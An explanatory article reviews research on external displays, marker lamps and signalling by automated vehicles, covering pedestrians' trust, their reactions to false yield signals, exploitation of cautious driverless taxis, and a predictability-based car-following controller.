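An external display can be text, a symbol, a band of lights around the car or a path projected onto the road. It is most useful when the car's movement is ambiguous, such as when a taxi creeps towards a crossing at walking pace. *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior* (Holländer, Colley and colleagues, 2019) found that people base their decision to cross mainly on the vehicle's motion, but decide faster with a display.

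Displays also raised trust in *eHMI for All* (2026), where people met automated vehicles in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. With a display, their average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72, and their rating of how understandable the vehicle was rose from 3.11 to 3.93. But as with displays for occupants, higher average trust doesn't show whether people would notice a false signal.

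The same signal can also mean different things in different places. TU Dresden's *Successful defense of Daniel Eisele's phD thesis* (2025) summarizes five experiments in which displays helped vehicles and pedestrians communicate, but context strongly influenced how people interpreted them. A University of Glasgow team had 24 people walk or run outdoors in headsets that added a simulated car to the scene. One of the car's two displays was a ring of lights that turned green when the person could continue and red when they should stop. These colours match traffic lights, but red lights on a car normally mean that the car is stopping, so someone who read the ring that way would keep going when the designers intended them to stop.

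### Marker lamps

A marker lamp shows that software is driving, but not whether the car will stop. People who see the lamp can understand why the person in the driver's seat is reading, and know not to look to that person for a signal.

Rules on these lamps vary by place, and much of the guidance is voluntary. SAE recommends blue-green, which other vehicle lights do not use. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California would allow turquoise lamps on its test cars and Nevada would allow them on production cars. The lamps were meant for the Level 3 system that the company has since dropped.

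*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied a zone in China where the commercial driverless taxis carry a rooftop light that shows when they are driving themselves. Waymo's taxis in the United States have a small roof display that can show drivers behind that the car is yielding to a pedestrian. They otherwise use ordinary signals. Nordhoff's team interviewed people about automated vehicles, and 33 of them mentioned the vehicles' indicators, headlights or hazard lights.

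A lamp would add little to a taxi that people already recognize as automated. In the US interviews, 50 of the 52 people identified automated vehicles by their sensors, 34 by the absence of a driver and 23 by the branding. A lamp would be more useful on a private car that looks like any other. Ten people wanted vehicles to show whether the human or the automation was in control, particularly Teslas. But a Tesla's driver is supposed to supervise the automation, and a lamp on a Level 2 car could suggest to everyone, including the driver, that she doesn't have to supervise it.

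It is uncertain whether people behave differently towards a car they know to be automated. In *Studying pedestrians’ crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019) found no difference in 55 people's intentions to cross in front of automated and conventional vehicles. The participants watched 360-degree videos and did not cross a real road.

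### What happens when a display is wrong?

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports the first experiment on overtrust in external displays. Eighteen people each tried to cross a virtual road 12 times. The approaching car showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. On the ninth attempt, nine participants saw the wrong display, either the green figure on a car that kept going or the hand on a car that stopped.

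All nine waited, and their trust in the display, confidence in the car and feeling of safety fell sharply, then recovered on the next trial. In the other 207 trials, everyone followed the display. Nobody told the experimenter that the display had made a mistake, and only two people said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected.

Holländer and colleagues think the quick recovery could lead to overtrust. The crossing decisions are more reassuring, since the people who saw a false green figure did not step out. They must have noticed that the car wasn't slowing. Those who saw a false hand didn't cross even though the car had stopped, so people seem to have followed whichever cue was more cautious. But only four or five people saw the false green figure, which is the dangerous error, and that is far too few to show that pedestrians are safe from it.

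Kaleefathullah and colleagues studied that error on a larger scale. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator where they could walk freely. A pulsing band of light on the car meant it was yielding. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after. The team excluded seven people who kept walking in front of cars that weren't stopping.

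After 18 correct signals, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h. About 35% of the participants walked onto the road, and the car hit some of them. Those who stepped out had started walking as soon as the light came on and realized too late that the car was not slowing down. The timing of the earlier signals made no significant difference.

The two experiments are compatible. If 35% of people step out at a false signal, there is still a 12% chance that none of five will, and an 18% chance that none of four will.

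In Kaleefathullah's study, trust in the car dropped to about 2 out of 10 after the false signal and recovered as soon as the display worked again. On the final crossing, the display gave another false signal. Nobody in the group used to early signals stepped out, but some people in the other group did. The team suggests that the first group had learned to use the extra second to check whether the car was really slowing. If so, their behaviour had changed in a useful way even though their trust quickly returned, and a questionnaire alone would not have shown this.

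These people had good reason to expect the car to stop, because they had read what the light meant in the instructions and it had been right every time. But 18 correct signals can't rule out a display that is wrong 15% of the time, and they would have lost almost nothing by waiting a second to check. Participants also knew that the car couldn't hurt them, so the share who would step out on a real road might be lower than 35%.

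Even a much lower share would matter for a large fleet. Suppose its cars signal a million times a day that they are yielding, and one signal in 100,000 is false. If people reacted as they did in the simulator, three or four a day would step in front of a car that wasn't stopping. Automatic braking would protect some of them, depending on how early the car detected them.

A familiar signal may be riskier than a novel one. In *Hello, Is It Me You're Stopping For?* (Lee, 2024), people responded to a familiar signal by crossing early, whether or not the car was going to stop, and had more collisions than with a novel signal. Designers usually want signals to be easy to understand, but here that ease made people quicker to act on a false message.

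### Is a lamp alone safer than a display?

*Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Faas, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) compared a marker lamp that showed only that the car was driving itself with a lamp plus a display of the car's intention to yield. The lamp alone can't falsely signal that the car will yield, so it might seem safer. The study showed 67 people videos of repeated encounters, and with both designs their trust grew and they started crossing earlier as they gained experience. Some of them then saw the car fail to yield.

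Trust fell after the failure and soon recovered, but it fell further among people who had only the lamp. Their odds of a collision were also 7.3 times those of people with the intention display. If 5% of the people with the display had collided, for example, about 28% of those with only the lamp would have. Faas and colleagues concluded that a lamp alone can cause overtrust and recommended adding a message about intention.

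A likely explanation is that people learned from the lamp to expect a careful car, but the lamp didn't warn them when the car wasn't going to stop. With an intention display, the absence of the signal can serve as that warning, though *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have paid very little attention to what people infer from an unlit display. The warning works only if the display stays dark whenever the car isn't yielding, so it would not have helped in Kaleefathullah's simulator, where the display was faulty.

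On this evidence, the safest display lights up once the car has begun braking and goes out if the braking stops. Turning the light on earlier makes people cross sooner, but they have to act before they can check the signal against the car's movement.

### What has real traffic added?

Most of these results come from simulators and videos, and studies on public roads are rare. Large (2025) notes that many display designs lack a theoretical basis or any empirical test.

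Chang and colleagues had 33 people repeatedly walk over a zebra crossing without traffic lights for 20 minutes. Among the ordinary traffic, a self-driving Pony AI taxi drove past repeatedly, with a safety driver on board who never intervened. People trusted automated vehicles more afterwards, and those who felt safest interacting with them trusted them most.

People who said they were prone to mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic, also reported more trust in the vehicles. Chang and colleagues suggest that the taxis' safe responses to such mistakes had reinforced their trust. The statistical model doesn't establish this, because the link between errors and trust did not grow significantly during the experiment. Careless pedestrians may have been more trusting from the start. Either way, people who trusted the vehicles more were also more likely to depend on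 them to respond safely to a mistake.

The rise in trust may have been warranted, since the taxis responded safely every time. But the experiment covered only 11 hours of crossing in total, so it could not show how people react to a rare failure. All the automated vehicles also had rooftop lights, so the experiment could not isolate the lights' effect.

### Playing chicken with a cautious car

Someone who is sure that a car will stop may take advantage of it. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses this with the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. In this version with invented payoffs, the pedestrian's comes first and the car's second:

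| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

The car does better by yielding if the pedestrian crosses, and she does better by waiting if the car keeps going. With these payoffs, she gains by crossing only if she thinks the chance that the car will keep going is below about 0.1%.

Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at 1 and being hit at −1,000. A human driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. If the chance that he won't stop is 1%, her expected payoff from crossing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, so she waits. If the chance for an automated car is 0.01%, her expected payoff is about +0.9, so she crosses. The preference for stopping over hitting her is the same in both cases, but she can rely more on the automated car to act on it.

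Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to behave "with impunity" and that cities may become more pedestrian-oriented. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, the model also suggests that automated vehicles' slow progress through urban traffic could hamper their adoption.

The argument holds only if the car has enough distance to brake, as Millard-Ball specifies in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. The car in the earlier example needed 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it couldn't stop in time for someone who stepped out 15 metres ahead. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. A marker lamp would let them do so, which could make exploitation easier.

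"Impunity" is also too strong a word. A person who stepped in front of cars twice a day, with a 0.01% chance each time that the car wouldn't stop, would be hit about once every 14 years on average. This looks worthwhile under the payoffs only because the harm of a collision is set at 1,000 times the benefit of not waiting, and most people would presumably put it far higher.

### How people treat driverless taxis

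Nordhoff's interviews describe people both exploiting automated vehicles and being cautious around them. Ten people said they had taken advantage of the vehicles or seen others do so, by cutting in front of them, slowing them down or stepping into their path. One liked to wait until the last second and then step off the kerb to make a car stop. Another rode a bicycle slowly in front of automated taxis to see what they would do, until one came to a complete stop.

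Caution was more common. Nineteen people were more careful around automated vehicles than around other cars, 17 let them go first and 15 kept a greater distance. One person could report several responses, and the team recruited some participants through an online forum about self-driving cars, so the numbers don't measure how common each response is among the public. They do show that the model's prediction holds for only some people. A few people can still cause considerable delay, because each taxi that stops holds up the traffic behind it. Seventeen people described growing frustration or anger, for example when a vehicle got stuck or hesitated at a junction.

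Operators have responded by making their cars more assertive. Waymo said in 2025 that it had done this so that its taxis would fit in better with busy traffic. A more assertive car need not give way to someone who is still standing on the kerb, which reduces needless hesitation. Pedestrians keep their advantage, though, because they can still expect the car to try to stop once they have stepped out.

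When an autonomous vehicle brakes early, a pedestrian can see that she can cross, but so can someone who is only pretending to step out. Holding speed until the pedestrian commits to crossing makes bluffing less attractive, but it may also make the vehicle harder to predict for honest pedestrians, who have to decide with less information. Operators could limit this tactic to places where nobody has priority and the vehicle can still stop in time. At a marked crossing, where the law may require the vehicle to yield, braking early is the better choice even if some people abuse it.

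### A car that is easier to follow

Drivers behind an automated car have a similar problem to pedestrians, because they may not see why it is braking. Eighteen of the people Nordhoff's team interviewed were unsure what automated vehicles would do next, and seven mentioned sudden stops.

Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers*, propose a controller that takes the following driver's expectations into account. At each step, it chooses the accelerations that minimize this cost:

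cost = error in the gap to the car ahead + α × difference between the plan and what the driver behind expects

The first part makes the car keep a steady time gap to the traffic in front. The second penalizes surprising the driver behind, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The software can't measure that driver's expectations, so it has to estimate them. One version assumes the driver expects the car to keep its current acceleration. The other uses a neural network that predicts the car's acceleration from the last ten seconds of driving.

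The model then updates a trust score. It converts the difference into a performance score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the car did exactly what the driver expected. If performance is at least 0.8, trust rises by a tenth of it. Otherwise, trust falls by a tenth of the shortfall from 1:

- Performance of 0.96: trust rises by 0.096.
- Performance of 0.71: trust falls by 0.029.

One predictable step thus outweighs three surprising ones, which would be far too forgiving if a single sudden stop can frighten a driver.

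Ozkan and Ma simulated trips behind traffic that followed either standard speed profiles or recorded commutes. On a motorway profile, raising α from 0 to 1 increased the final trust score from 44.4 to 53.4 in the version with the neural network. The typical error in predicting the car's acceleration fell from 0.52 to 0.35 m/s². Across all profiles, trust rose by 7% to 30%.

No one rated their trust in these tests. In the model, trust means predictability, so a controller that rewards predictability was bound to raise it. Ozkan and Ma also trained the neural network on simulated trips by a car that already used their method, so the network learned how such a car behaves rather than what human drivers expect. They plan tests with people in a driving simulator.

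The idea is still useful, because a driver who can predict the car ahead has more time to respond. But a car that always follows too closely is predictable too, so predictability can't replace a safe gap. The simulated car also never braked harder than 3 m/s². In an emergency it would need to brake much harder, however much that surprised the driver behind. It could make up for some of the surprise by leaving more room ahead of it beforehand.

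### Who is the signal for?

An external display can mislead pedestrians even when it is correct. If a car lights up because it is yielding to a man at the next crossing, a woman standing nearer may think the signal is meant for her. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for someone else, but that is hard to remember when a car is a few seconds away.

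A car can reduce the problem by displaying "I am braking", which is true for everyone who can see it, instead of "I intend to yield to you", which is true for only some of them. A display of braking also leaves the pedestrian to decide whether to cross. But it doesn't confirm that the car has detected her, which 30 of the people in the US interviews wanted to know.

Learning what to expect is harder when several vehicles signal at once. In the study of shared spaces, people trusted vehicles more when all of them projected their planned paths onto the ground than when none did. However, nine participants found the projections hard to interpret quickly when vehicles changed what they were doing. On a two-lane road, one car may stop and invite a pedestrian to cross while blocking the pedestrian's view of a second car that isn't stopping.

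Tran (2024) discusses connected displays, which would wait to show that a car is yielding until nearby vehicles had confirmed that they were stopping too. This would reduce clutter, but the signal would depend on data from other machines, which can be false or late. The system also couldn't include an old car without a radio to send that data. Tran cites evidence that pedestrians may hesitate to trust such a system, which would be sensible in mixed traffic.

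Light signals don't help blind pedestrians, and losing eye contact with drivers affects them little because they never had it. Eleven interviewees wanted signals that work for people with impaired sight or hearing. Sound is the obvious addition, and 27 people liked the idea of hearing an automated vehicle approach, but 11 objected to the noise or the extra distraction. A spoken "you can cross" also reaches people at the junction who should not cross.

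Children may not understand a symbol, or may follow it without checking the road. The false-signal experiments can't show how children would react, since Kaleefathullah's participants were 18 to 35 and Holländer's youngest was 18. Even adults may overlook a band of lights if nobody has explained it to them. A vehicle's signal therefore doesn't guarantee that the person in front of it knows what the vehicle will do, and the vehicle has to be ready to stop for someone who has missed or misunderstood the signal.
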